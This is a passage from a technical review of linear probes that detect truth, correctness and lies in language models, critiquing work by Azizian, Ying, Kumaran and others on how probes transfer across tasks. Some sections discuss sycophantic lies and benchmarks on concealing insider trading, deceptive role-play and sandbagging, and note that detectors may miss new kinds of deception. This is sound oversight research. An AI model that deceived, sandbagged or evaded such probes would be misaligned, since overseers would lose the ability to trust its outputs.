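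Deliberate falsehoods may be easier to detect, because the model has the correct information. Bürger and colleagues had LLaMA3-8B-Instruct play roles such as an estate agent who is asked about pests, in some cases after the prompt had said that the house has termites. Their classifier, trained only on simple factual sentences, correctly sorted 93.8% of 104 replies that were clearly lies or clearly truthful. Difference of means scored 90.5% and logistic regression 79%, although logistic regression had done slightly better than the other two methods on new topics. In the scenarios that invite a lie, the prompt usually supplies the fact that the reply denies. The test is therefore evidence that the direction extends to contradictions between a reply and its context, but weaker evidence about lies that depend on what the model learned in training.

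In each of these tests, the probe is applied to an answer that is already complete. The model's state may be different while it is generating an answer, and a model that processes a sentence correctly can still reply incorrectly. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, adding a negation shifted Llama-3.1-8B's output towards the right completion in 97.4% of cases, but the model ranked the right completion above the wrong one for only 50.5% of the negated prompts. Attention in the later layers promoted words associated with the negated term, so "An animal that cannot fly is a" could end in "bird". When the researchers disabled attention to earlier words from a suitable layer onwards, accuracy rose to 67.8%.

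## Probes on the model's own right and wrong answers

To catch a model's mistakes, researchers can train probes on its own answers instead of prepared statements. They ask the model a set of questions, label each answer correct or incorrect using an answer key, and train a probe to predict the label from the model's activations.

A model's own right and wrong answers are harder to interpret than pairs of prepared statements that differ in little except their truth. A model usually gives one answer per question, so its right and wrong answers come from different questions. The right answers tend to come from easier questions, so a probe may detect only that a question is easy.

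In 2024, Orgad and colleagues trained probes of this kind on a wide range of question sets. The probes transferred between sets that required a similar skill, such as recalling facts, but not between sets that required different skills. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness instead of a universal one.

### Seven question sets

A year later, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared the directions of such probes, as well as their transfer, across seven question sets. Natural Questions (NQ), SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD cover general knowledge, and TriviaQA and SQuAD include a passage to read. BioASQ asks about biology, SVAMP has simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K has longer mathematical word problems.

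Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered the questions, and another language model graded the answers against the key. For each question set, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the stop token, which marks the end of the answer. Their main results are for the last layer of the Qwen model. They report similar results for the other two models, for a layer three quarters of the way through, and for the token before the stop token.

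They then tested each probe on all seven sets. Probes for TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA transferred to one another, while the biology and mathematics probes did not transfer to other sets. In most other combinations, the probe had a much lower AUROC than one trained on the set being tested.

The plain cosines between the probes followed a similar pattern. Most were below 0.5, but the cosine between the TriviaQA and NQ probes was above 0.7, and probes transferred well between these two sets. Across all combinations, cosine and transfer correlated at 0.59. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have many "geometries of truth" that are task-dependent and "irreconcilable".

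### How orthogonal the directions are

The word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong. Azizian and colleagues call probes near-orthogonal if their cosine is below 0.5, but in the Qwen model's 3,584 dimensions, that threshold is 30 standard deviations above the average cosine between random directions. The word also doesn't fit the factual sets, where the TriviaQA and NQ directions are less than 46 degrees apart.

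A correlation of 0.59 means that cosine similarity accounts for 35% of the variation in transfer, whereas covariance-weighted similarity accounted for 98% in the experiments by Ying and colleagues. Azizian and colleagues call the low similarity "the cause for the performance drops", but the correlation can't establish this. Poorly estimated probes would have both low cosines and poor transfer even if the tasks shared a signal.

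They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that sets most weights to exactly zero. These did about as well as the ordinary probes on the tasks they were trained on. The coordinates with non-zero weights, called the probe's support, overlapped by less than 15% for most pairs of tasks, but by more than 30% for TriviaQA and NQ.

Small overlaps between sparse probes are weak evidence of separate signals, because the coordinates a probe selects depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two coordinates of the activations are nearly identical, and both track correctness on every task. A sparse probe needs only one of them, and small differences in the training data determine which. If the biology probe uses the first and the trivia probe uses the second, their overlap and cosine are both zero, yet they give nearly the same scores. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees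 would put the common signal on a single coordinate, and both probes would then select it. Since a model's features may not line up with the original axes, a useful baseline would be the overlap between two sparse probes for the *same* task, trained on separate questions.

As further evidence, Azizian and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar activations close together. Most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. However, a cluster's position does not determine the direction from wrong to right answers within it. Moving a whole cluster changes all its probe scores by the same amount, so the ranking of its answers, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same.

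Such a shift does matter when the threshold is fixed. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and used them on the seventh, aiming to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers. On average the probes accepted 34%, but the rate varied so much between tasks that its 80th percentile was 69%. A more cautious way of setting the threshold, designed for multiple tasks, reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%. Either a shifted cluster or a misaligned direction could cause these failures.

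### Mixing tasks and combining probes

A probe trained on a single task may learn too many of that task's peculiarities. To test this, Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of seven tasks together and tested them on the one left out. These probes performed much worse than probes trained on the left-out task itself, although joint training has restored transfer on other collections of tasks.

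A more flexible classifier trained on the same six tasks did about as well as the linear probe. It had 16 small neural networks and a gate that selected which of them to use for each activation. Even when the researchers chose the classifier's settings by looking at the test results, it did worse than a probe trained on the target task. The difficulty therefore doesn't seem to come from the probe being linear.

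Azizian and colleagues next looked for the best weighted sum of the six probes for the other tasks, using labelled examples from the target task to choose the weights. This combined probe was worse than one trained freely on the target. They regard this as direct evidence of orthogonality, since the target's direction must lie partly outside the space spanned by the other six.

That conclusion holds for the probes' weights, but the tasks could still share a signal, because weights also depend on the noise a probe has to cancel. If biology questions share a correctness signal with the other tasks but have their own sources of noise, the best biology probe will include weights that cancel this noise. Those weights wouldn't help the six other probes, so the weighted sum of those probes will do worse on biology questions even though the signal is the same.

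The last comparison tested a probe trained on all seven tasks together against the plain sum of the seven task-specific probes. The two did about equally well, and both fell slightly short of the task-specific probes used individually. Azizian and colleagues argue that overlapping probes would have interfered destructively when added, so the directions must be approximately orthogonal. But probes interfere destructively only if they point in opposing directions. If all seven pointed the same way, their sum would too, and it would rank answers just as well.

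The success of the summed scores is some evidence against the probes reading separate signals. Suppose that each probe has an AUROC of 0.85 on its own task, and that on any task the seven probes' scores vary independently and by the same amount. If the other six scores contain no information about that task's answers, adding them leaves the gap between right and wrong answers unchanged but multiplies the noise variance by seven. The AUROC would then fall to 0.65, much more than a slight shortfall. So either the other six probes' scores hardly vary on the target task, or they contain some information about its answers. Measuring how the seven scores correlate on each task would show which is true.

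### Predicting success before the answer

Probes can also predict correctness before the model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the last token of the question in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed the difference between the mean activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong. A probe at this position can't assess the answer, so it measures something closer to the model's chance of answering correctly.

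They trained the probe on TriviaQA and applied it to five other datasets. Three contain questions about single facts: the country a city is in, a notable person's birth year, and the country that won a particular Olympic gold medal. The fourth contains sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the fifth is GSM8K.

For comparison, the researchers asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. They also trained classifiers to predict the model's success from the question alone, using numerical summaries of its text from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the probe's advantage in AUROC over the best of these baselines, multiplied by 100.

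| Test set | Advantage of the TriviaQA probe, range over models |
|---|---|
| Notable people | 10–22 |
| Cities | 5–18 |
| Olympic medals | 4–15 |
| Simple sums | 28–39 |
| GSM8K | no useful prediction by any method |

A text-only classifier slightly outperformed the probe on new TriviaQA questions but not on the other sets, presumably because it had learned which trivia topics the model tends to answer correctly. The probe's direction must therefore include information about the model's abilities that isn't in the wording of the question.

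The trivia probe predicted success on simple sums, with a larger margin over the baselines than on any of the factual sets. This counts against Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' suggestion that factual and arithmetic correctness may have distinct directions. A better distinction may be between questions that a model can answer at once and those that take several steps. When a model has just read a word problem, it has not started the calculation, and its activations may contain little information about whether it will make a mistake in a later step. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because Azizian and colleagues read the activations after the answer and still found GSM8K isolated.

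About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a fairly robust direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540, but the AUROC on GSM8K stayed near chance however many were used. In models that sometimes answered "I don't know", these replies were strongly associated with the probe's score. The direction may therefore represent confidence, or familiarity with the subject, and predict correctness only because models are more often right about familiar subjects.

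### Differences between model families

How the developer trained the model may affect whether such a direction transfers. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes at the end of the prompt in Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. He used TriviaQA, the factual set PopQA, and his own ConfabQA, which has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. He applied each probe to the other two sets without refitting it.

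Kazei measured a probe's margin, which is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. Llama's probes had an average margin of 18.9 percentage points on their own question sets and 15.2 points on the others, so they kept 81% of their margin. Gemma's and Qwen's probes had negative average margins on the other sets, at −54% of the original margin for Gemma and −14% for Qwen, whose margin was already small on its probes' own sets.

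A probe can have a negative margin and still rank right answers above wrong ones, because accuracy depends on a threshold, and a threshold fitted to one question set can be badly placed for another. Gemma's large losses came mainly from two transfers to PopQA. AUROCs for these transfers would show whether the direction or the threshold caused the losses.

Model size does not seem to explain Llama's advantage. On PopQA, Llama's probe beat the best classifier based on the prompt alone by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for a larger Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Kazei suggests that the advantage may come from a stage in Llama 3's training in which Meta taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage.

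Refusals complicate the comparison because they count as incorrect. Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions, while Qwen refused 1.7%, so a probe that detects upcoming refusals could look like a correctness probe in Llama. But when Kazei dropped the refusals, the Llama probe's margin over the prompt-based classifiers on PopQA only fell from 24.9 to 20.8 points. Kazei only checked probes tested on the dataset they were trained on, so refusals may still account for more of the transfer between datasets.

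### Several answers to the same question

Multiple-choice questions let researchers compare right and wrong answers to the same question. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this with five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They paired each question with each candidate answer and recorded the activation at the end. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, which cancels much of what depends only on the question, including its difficulty. They then averaged these differences over fifty questions to get a direction. Because the candidate answers come from the benchmark, the method measures the model's assessment of supplied answers rather than answers it wrote itself.

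To answer a new question, they chose the candidate with the highest score along the direction. The baseline was to choose the candidate the model gave the highest probability per token. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a direction from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. HellaSwag asks for the most natural continuation of a passage, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions.

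| Test set and direction | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, ARC direction | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology, ARC direction | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry, ARC direction | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history, ARC direction | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag, ARC direction | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| HellaSwag, own direction | +6.4 | −4.7 | −16.4 |
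| TruthfulQA, ARC direction | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The science direction helped with world history, which shares little vocabulary with science, so the direction can't depend only on scientific terms. It lowered performance on HellaSwag by 11 to 27 points. Armstrong and colleagues infer that factual correctness and the coherence of a continuation have separate directions.

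The losses on HellaSwag make this separation look larger than it is. Even directions fitted to HellaSwag itself did worse than the baseline in Gemma and Llama. In Llama, only about 10 of the 27 points lost come from using the science direction instead of HellaSwag's own. The baseline also has an advantage, because choosing the most likely text is close to the HellaSwag task. Losses are measured against that baseline, not chance, so a loss doesn't show that the direction ranked the right continuation below the wrong ones.

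Armstrong and colleagues use the plain cosines between the directions for ARC, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA to explain the pattern of transfer. No cosine exceeded 0.31 in any model, and all were below 0.16 in absolute value in the smaller Qwen and Llama models. Yet the ARC direction transferred to MMLU biology in both of these models, and in the Qwen model it gained 20.4 points while MMLU's own direction gained nothing. Armstrong and colleagues blame MMLU's poor result on having only 10 to 30 examples per subject for estimating a direction. A small cosine between a useful direction and a badly estimated one is very weak evidence about how the model represents the two subjects.

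TruthfulQA gives better evidence of a separate signal, since its own direction gained 38 to 45 points and the ARC direction gained only 5 to 13. But that signal may reflect how the answers are worded rather than a second kind of truth. Right answers in TruthfulQA often deny a misconception or decline to confirm it, and fifty examples might be enough for a probe to learn that wording. Testing the TruthfulQA direction on questions where the cautious answer is wrong would help to distinguish these explanations.

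The ARC direction did not help to choose among answers the model wrote itself. Armstrong and colleagues had a model produce five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the direction to choose one. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% if a right answer had been chosen whenever there was one. They attribute the failure to format, because the answers varied in length and wording, unlike the short candidates in ARC. Another possible reason is that the model's wrong answers are ones it rates as plausible, which may make them harder to tell from right ones.

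### One-way transfer

A probe can transfer well from one task to another but badly in reverse, and the cosine similarity between two probe directions can't capture this difference because it is symmetric. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found a large asymmetry in transfer in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered TriviaQA questions and items from MNLI, where it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers then showed the model each of its answers, asked it to judge, "Y" or "N", whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again.

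The probes were trained on activations at the line break directly after the answer. The line break comes before the request for a verdict, so these activations can't depend on that request. The MNLI data include only the 3,395 "neutral" cases, because the model almost always endorsed its answers on the others. The table gives AUROCs within each task and for transfer between tasks.

| What the probe predicts | Within TriviaQA | Within MNLI | MNLI to TriviaQA | TriviaQA to MNLI | Cosine |
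|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict on its answer | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.934 | 0.587 | 0.132 |
| The verdict, wrong answers only | 0.958 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.573 | 0.143 |
| Whether the second answer is right | 0.891 | 0.697 | 0.549 | 0.560 | 0.051 |
| The same, if the first was wrong and the model changed it | 0.621 | 0.862 | 0.477 | 0.547 | 0.027 |

The probe for verdicts on MNLI transferred well to TriviaQA, but the TriviaQA probe performed close to chance on MNLI. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI direction captures a general feature of evaluation, which the model also uses on TriviaQA, while the TriviaQA direction is too specific to that task to transfer.

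An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate track the verdict in both tasks, with a gap of 2 between the class averages and a spread of 1 within each class. In TriviaQA, the second coordinate also tracks the verdict, with a gap of 4 and a spread of 1. In MNLI, it is unrelated to the verdict and has a spread of 3. If the noise in the two coordinates is independent, the best probe for TriviaQA has weights (1, 2) and the best probe for MNLI has weights (1, 0).

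The MNLI probe gives the second coordinate no weight. On TriviaQA, its scores have a gap of 2 and a spread of 1, so its AUROC is 0.92. On MNLI, the TriviaQA probe's scores also have a gap of 2, but its weight of 2 on the second coordinate adds a lot of noise. This raises the spread to √(1² + 6²), or about 6.1, and the AUROC is only 0.59. The cosine between the two probes is 0.45 in both directions of transfer, but the asymmetry does show up in the correlation between their scores (their Mahalanobis similarity), which is 0.77 on the TriviaQA data and 0.23 on the MNLI data.

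Transfer can also be uneven because the signal is stronger in one task than in the other. If activations varied in the same way within the classes of both tasks, a transferred probe's signal-to-noise ratio would be the same fraction of the target's own best probe's ratio in both directions. Assuming bell-shaped scores, the AUROCs of 0.986 for TriviaQA and 0.868 for MNLI correspond to ratios of about 3.1 and 1.6. The AUROC of 0.934 for transfer from MNLI to TriviaQA would then imply about 0.78 for transfer from TriviaQA to MNLI. The measured value was 0.587, so signal strength probably explains part of the asymmetry. The rest may come from differences in how the activations vary, as in the example.

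Successful transfer in one direction is therefore evidence of a shared signal, even if transfer fails in the other. But the signal these two tasks share reflects whether the model endorses an answer, not whether the answer is correct. On TriviaQA, Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the model's verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Probes for the correctness of the second answer barely transferred in either direction when the researchers included all trials.

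### What else separates right answers from wrong ones

Most of these studies observe which questions a model gets right and cannot vary correctness without also changing other things. Difficulty is the most obvious confound. Facts about obscure people and places are harder to recall, so a probe for obscurity could predict correctness on TriviaQA, NQ, SimpleQA and PopQA. Math word problems are hard for other reasons, such as the number of steps. If the probes detected only these different kinds of difficulty and nothing about the answers, we would still expect the factual datasets to cluster together and mathematics to be separate.

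Kazei tried to control for this by building classifiers from features of the prompt, including its words, its length, any year it mentions and the difficulty category he had assigned to the question. On ConfabQA, Llama's correctness probe was 24.9 points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, but only 2.4 points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. For Gemma, the margins were 21.6 and 1.7 points. The probes' margins over the classifiers were larger on PopQA and TriviaQA.

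Kumaran and colleagues measured how hard each question was for the model by sampling 20 answers and counting how many were right. They combined this measure with the model's stated confidence, its verdict and the probability of its answer. Together these predicted, with an AUROC of 0.915, whether the second answer would be right. Adding the probe raised the AUROC to 0.934. The probe evidently adds some information, but most of the predictive information is available without it.

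Differences in topic can hide a shared correctness signal as well as imitate one. If a model answers geography questions well and sport questions badly, a probe trained on mixed trivia can gain accuracy by detecting the topic. Detecting the topic is useless or misleading on a set of only biology questions, so the probe may fail to transfer even if the model represents correctness the same way across topics. Balancing right and wrong answers within each topic would stop the probe from gaining accuracy this way.

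The format of the answers also differs between tasks. GSM8K answers end in a number, usually after some working, while NQ answers may be a single name, so the activation at the last token reflects different immediate contexts. Azizian and colleagues' comparison between tasks is therefore partly a comparison between formats. Asking for short factual answers and numerical answers in the same form would help to separate the effect of format from that of the kind of knowledge involved.

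Grading errors make some labels wrong. If a grader marks a random 10% of right answers as wrong and 10% of wrong answers as right, and the two classes are equally large, even a perfect probe would have an AUROC of only 0.90. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a probe can learn the pattern. If the same grader favours longer answers in all seven question sets, probes may share a direction for length that looks like a shared direction for correctness.

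The right/wrong labels may contain enough errors to matter. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B grade the answers, and its grades had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 with those of a stronger model that could search the web. An automated check of 400 of his answer keys flagged 22 that were wrong or belonged to questions with a false premise. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's grades for first answers agreed with exact text matching in 93.2% of cases.

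Sampling several answers to each question would address many of these problems. If a model answers the same question correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others, a probe trained to tell those answers apart can't rely on the question's topic or difficulty. The probe could still be detecting the model's own judgement of its answer, which usually agrees with the grade. Separating that judgement from correctness would require cases in which the model judges a wrong answer to be right or a right answer to be wrong.

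## Pooling tasks and erasing directions

A probe that fails on a new task may still have learned a direction that both tasks share, mixed with signals specific to its training task. Researchers look for the shared part mainly by training one joint probe on several pooled tasks, or by erasing a direction from the activations and testing what a probe can still decode. They have used these methods to find directions that work across several tasks, even when a probe trained on one of those tasks fails on the others. However, a joint probe that works on every task may just be several separate probes added together.

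### How a shared signal gets lost

Suppose that on every task, the average activations for true and false statements are 2 apart along a coordinate shared by all tasks and 10 apart along a coordinate private to that task. Every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a task's private coordinate contains only noise on all other tasks.

A difference-of-means probe for task A gives a weight of 2 to the shared coordinate and 10 to A's private one. On task B, only the shared coordinate separates the classes, so their average scores differ by 2 × 2 = 4. A's private coordinate adds noise, which raises the standard deviation within each class to √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2. The probe's AUROC on task B is therefore 0.61, whereas a probe that used only the shared coordinate would reach 0.92 on both tasks.

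Pooling helps because averaging the difference of means over *n* tasks keeps the shared coordinate's weight at 2 but reduces each private coordinate's weight to 10/*n*. A probe built from two tasks has an AUROC of 0.65 on a new task, and one built from forty tasks has 0.87. Collecting more examples of task A alone would not help, because A's private signal is perfectly reliable on A.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

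Ying and colleagues used both pooling and erasure to test their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. They first assembled statements of five types.

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
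| Ethical | "This is wrong", about a wrongful act | "This is not wrong", about the same act |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims for each of the first four types, and the 4,000 ethical examples come from an existing dataset. Gemini produced the false claims by negating true ones, changing a quantity or substituting wrong information, so the word "not" probably appears mostly in false claims across all four types. Many false claims don't contain the word, so it can't explain near-perfect scores, but it may make the four types look more alike than they are.

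Two further datasets contain lies. For the *sycophantic* set, the model answered science and mathematics questions from MMLU, first without context and then after a user had claimed to be an expert and named a preferred answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model switches from its original answer to the user's. In the matching honest case, the user makes the same claim of expertise but prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe for agreement could not tell them apart. Llama-3.3-70B switched on 8.5% of the questions, less often when it was confident or its original answer was correct.

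For the *expectation-inverted* set, Ying and colleagues prompt the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects falsehoods, so the researchers label the true statements as lies. They also include three earlier benchmarks in which models deceive for a purpose, by concealing insider trading, playing a deceptive role, or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

Their main probes are logistic regressions on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the tokens of the reply. They chose this layer because probes there transferred best between the five types of statement, so the results show transfer under favourable conditions.

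Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for each of the five types also transferred well to the other four; for example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A probe trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitions, and one trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types. The 0.28 suggests that this last probe had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed, because its training labels were reversed.

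Ying and colleagues then trained a joint probe on all the datasets. On each dataset, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single dataset. They conclude that a general direction exists even where transfer between pairs of datasets fails.

This direction can't represent literal truth, because it has to score true statements higher when the user asks for a fact and false statements higher when the user asks for dishonesty. A feature for whether a reply is honest in its context would do this, but so would a combination of unrelated features.

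The plain cosine between most pairs of probes was close to zero, even for pairs with excellent transfer, such as definitions and empirical facts. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the many dimensions along which the activations hardly vary. They estimate that the data effectively occupy fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. Mahalanobis similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for plain cosine. This close fit follows largely from the statistics of linear classifiers, as the proof of the AUROC law showed, so it describes the pattern of transfer but doesn't explain its cause.

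### Removing the general directions first

A direction that works for only one kind of truth is hard to find by ordinary training, because a probe will also use any general signal in its data. Ying and colleagues therefore adapted iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020 that repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. Their version has two stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains together and project its direction out of every activation. Train a second probe on what remains, project its direction out as well, and continue. Each direction in the resulting series is perpendicular to the others and works across domains.
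2. With these directions gone, repeat the procedure for each domain separately, using only that domain's examples.

Between the two stages, they also removed directions shared by smaller groups, such as definitional, empirical and fictional claims. The main text gives 14 as the total number of shared directions removed, while the appendix gives 21 or 22.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few also did well on every domain. The directions from the second stage had high accuracy on their own domain and were close to chance on the others. So the activations evidently contain signals that each separate true from false in only one domain. It is less clear whether these signals represent truth, since a quirk in how Gemini worded the false claims about fiction would also produce a direction that works only on fiction.

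The procedure also doesn't show how many general features there are, because perpendicular directions can carry the same signal. In the earlier brain-imaging example, the first coordinate was a signal minus some noise and the second was that noise alone, so the weights (1, 1) recovered the signal exactly. After the experimenter projects this direction out, a probe can still use the weights (1, −1), which give the signal minus twice the noise. If the signal is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the second probe still has an AUROC of 0.92, so the procedure finds two directions for a single truth signal.

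Real activations seem to behave similarly. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of erasing the difference between right and wrong answers from the activations of five models. After 32 rounds of iterative projection, probes still had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.75. The other method searches for the single direction whose removal does the most damage, and removing that direction lowered the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that iterative projection is not ideal for erasing information. They used it because it supplies many accurate directions, and their evidence for specific signals doesn't depend on the number of directions.

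### Erasing one kind of truth

To look for signals that some domains share and others don't, Ying and colleagues turned to least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, a method from 2023. It removes all the linear information about a label while changing the activations as little as possible. For a true/false label, it replaces each activation *x* with

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

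where μ is the average activation, δ is the difference between the averages of the two classes, and Σ is the covariance matrix. The weights *w* measure how much of the signal an activation contains, and the formula subtracts that amount along δ, the direction in which the classes differ. This makes the two class averages equal, which leaves a linear probe nothing to use. In the two-coordinate example, *w* is proportional to (1, 1) and δ is (2, 0). The truth signal disappears from the first coordinate, and only noise remains in either.

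The researchers erased one of the five types at a time, then retrained probes on all the domains. Performance on the erased type fell to chance. Probes for the other types remained nearly perfect on their own data, so those types don't depend on the erased signal. But some probes no longer transferred between certain domains, and which transfers failed depended on the erased type. Those probes must have relied on something that the erasure removed.

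Ying and colleagues then fitted a model to all these results. In the model, each possible group of domains has a "capacity", and the performance of a probe trained on one domain and tested on another is assumed to be the sum of the capacities of the groups that include both. In the best fit, most of the capacity was in groups of three to six domains, such as ethical, definitional and logical claims together, rather than in a direction shared by all domains or in directions for single domains. The researchers describe this as a mathematical validation of their hypothesis.

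That is too strong, because the model assumes that erasing a domain removes every signal it shares with others. For a true/false label, LEACE removes only one direction. In the example with shared and private coordinates, erasing task A removes a direction that is mostly A's private coordinate, and the other tasks keep 96% of the gap between their class averages along the shared coordinate. Transfer between tasks B and C could then survive through a signal that all three tasks share, and anyone using the model would wrongly attribute it to a direction that A lacks.

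The original transfer results provide simpler evidence for signals of intermediate generality. Probes transfer well among five types of statement but mostly fail on two types of lie, so they must be using something that the five types share and the lies lack.

### Chat training and steering

Developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model by further training. Ying and colleagues compared the two stages to find out where the isolation of sycophantic lies comes from. In the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B. The similarity between the probe directions also fell. In two Qwen models, the similarity fell only when the researchers trained the probes with much stronger regularisation.

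Ying and colleagues suggest that this reorganisation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that either causes the other. Transfer was also fairly weak in the base models, so chat training can't be the only reason sycophantic lies are hard to detect.

The researchers also tested whether the directions affect what a model is likely to write. They used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions, pairing each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction to the activations at layer 15, then measured how much the difference between the log probabilities of the right and wrong answers changed.

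Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. If the two answers had started out equally likely, these changes would move the right answer's share from 50% to about 51% and 48%, respectively. The effects of domain-specific directions were about twice as large where the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and steering had almost no effect where it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore seems to have strengthened or weakened the model's existing preferences without correcting its mistakes.

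The general direction made both answers more likely, but it helped the wrong answer more. Ying and colleagues point out that the test favours directions learned from facts, since every question is factual, whereas the general direction also reflects sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The results therefore partly reflect how relevant each direction's training data was to the test. With effects this small, showing that the truth signal is responsible would also require a comparison with random directions of the same length.

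### A shared feature or a sum of separate ones

The main objection to the general direction is that Ying and colleagues found it with a joint probe trained on all the domains. They tested the probe on new examples but not on a new domain, so it could do well by adding up a separate direction for each domain.

The example with shared and private coordinates shows how hard the difference is to notice. The table gives AUROCs for joint difference-of-means probes when the tasks share a signal and when they have only private signals.

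| Number of tasks pooled | Shared signal, pooled tasks | Shared signal, new task | No shared signal, pooled tasks | No shared signal, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

With ten tasks, roughly the number Ying and colleagues used, the joint probe is almost perfect on the pooled tasks whether or not they share a signal. Only its performance on a new task depends on the shared signal. The objection has some empirical support, since Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as joint training.

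Ying and colleagues concede the point when they discuss why their general direction failed to steer the model. As one explanation, they suggest that general directions are "superpositions of domain-specific ones" and that only the specific ones influence the output. They infer that a general direction could then be used for monitoring but not for steering. But if it were purely a sum of specific directions, it would not help detect kinds of lie that were missing from its training data. They do warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new types of deception.

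The objection is weak for the five types of statement, because probes trained on only one type transferred to the others. A sum of directions that each work for only one type can't explain that transfer. The objection does matter for the two sets of lies. Probes trained without any sycophantic examples had an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic lies in the larger chat model, which suggests that these lies share a weak signal with factual truth. The joint probe did much better on them, but the difference could come entirely from a direction it learned from sycophantic examples.

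### Tasks left out of training

A fairer test of a joint probe is to leave the target task out of its training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already done this on a large scale in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect examples, covering 17 kinds of task. They trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 of these kinds. The other eight datasets covered the remaining three kinds: answering questions from memory, summarising articles and completing short texts.

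The table gives average accuracies on those eight datasets for probes on LLaMA-2-7B-chat. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets, none from the same kind of task | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets for the same kind of task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus the test dataset's own training examples | 79.1% | 71.6% |

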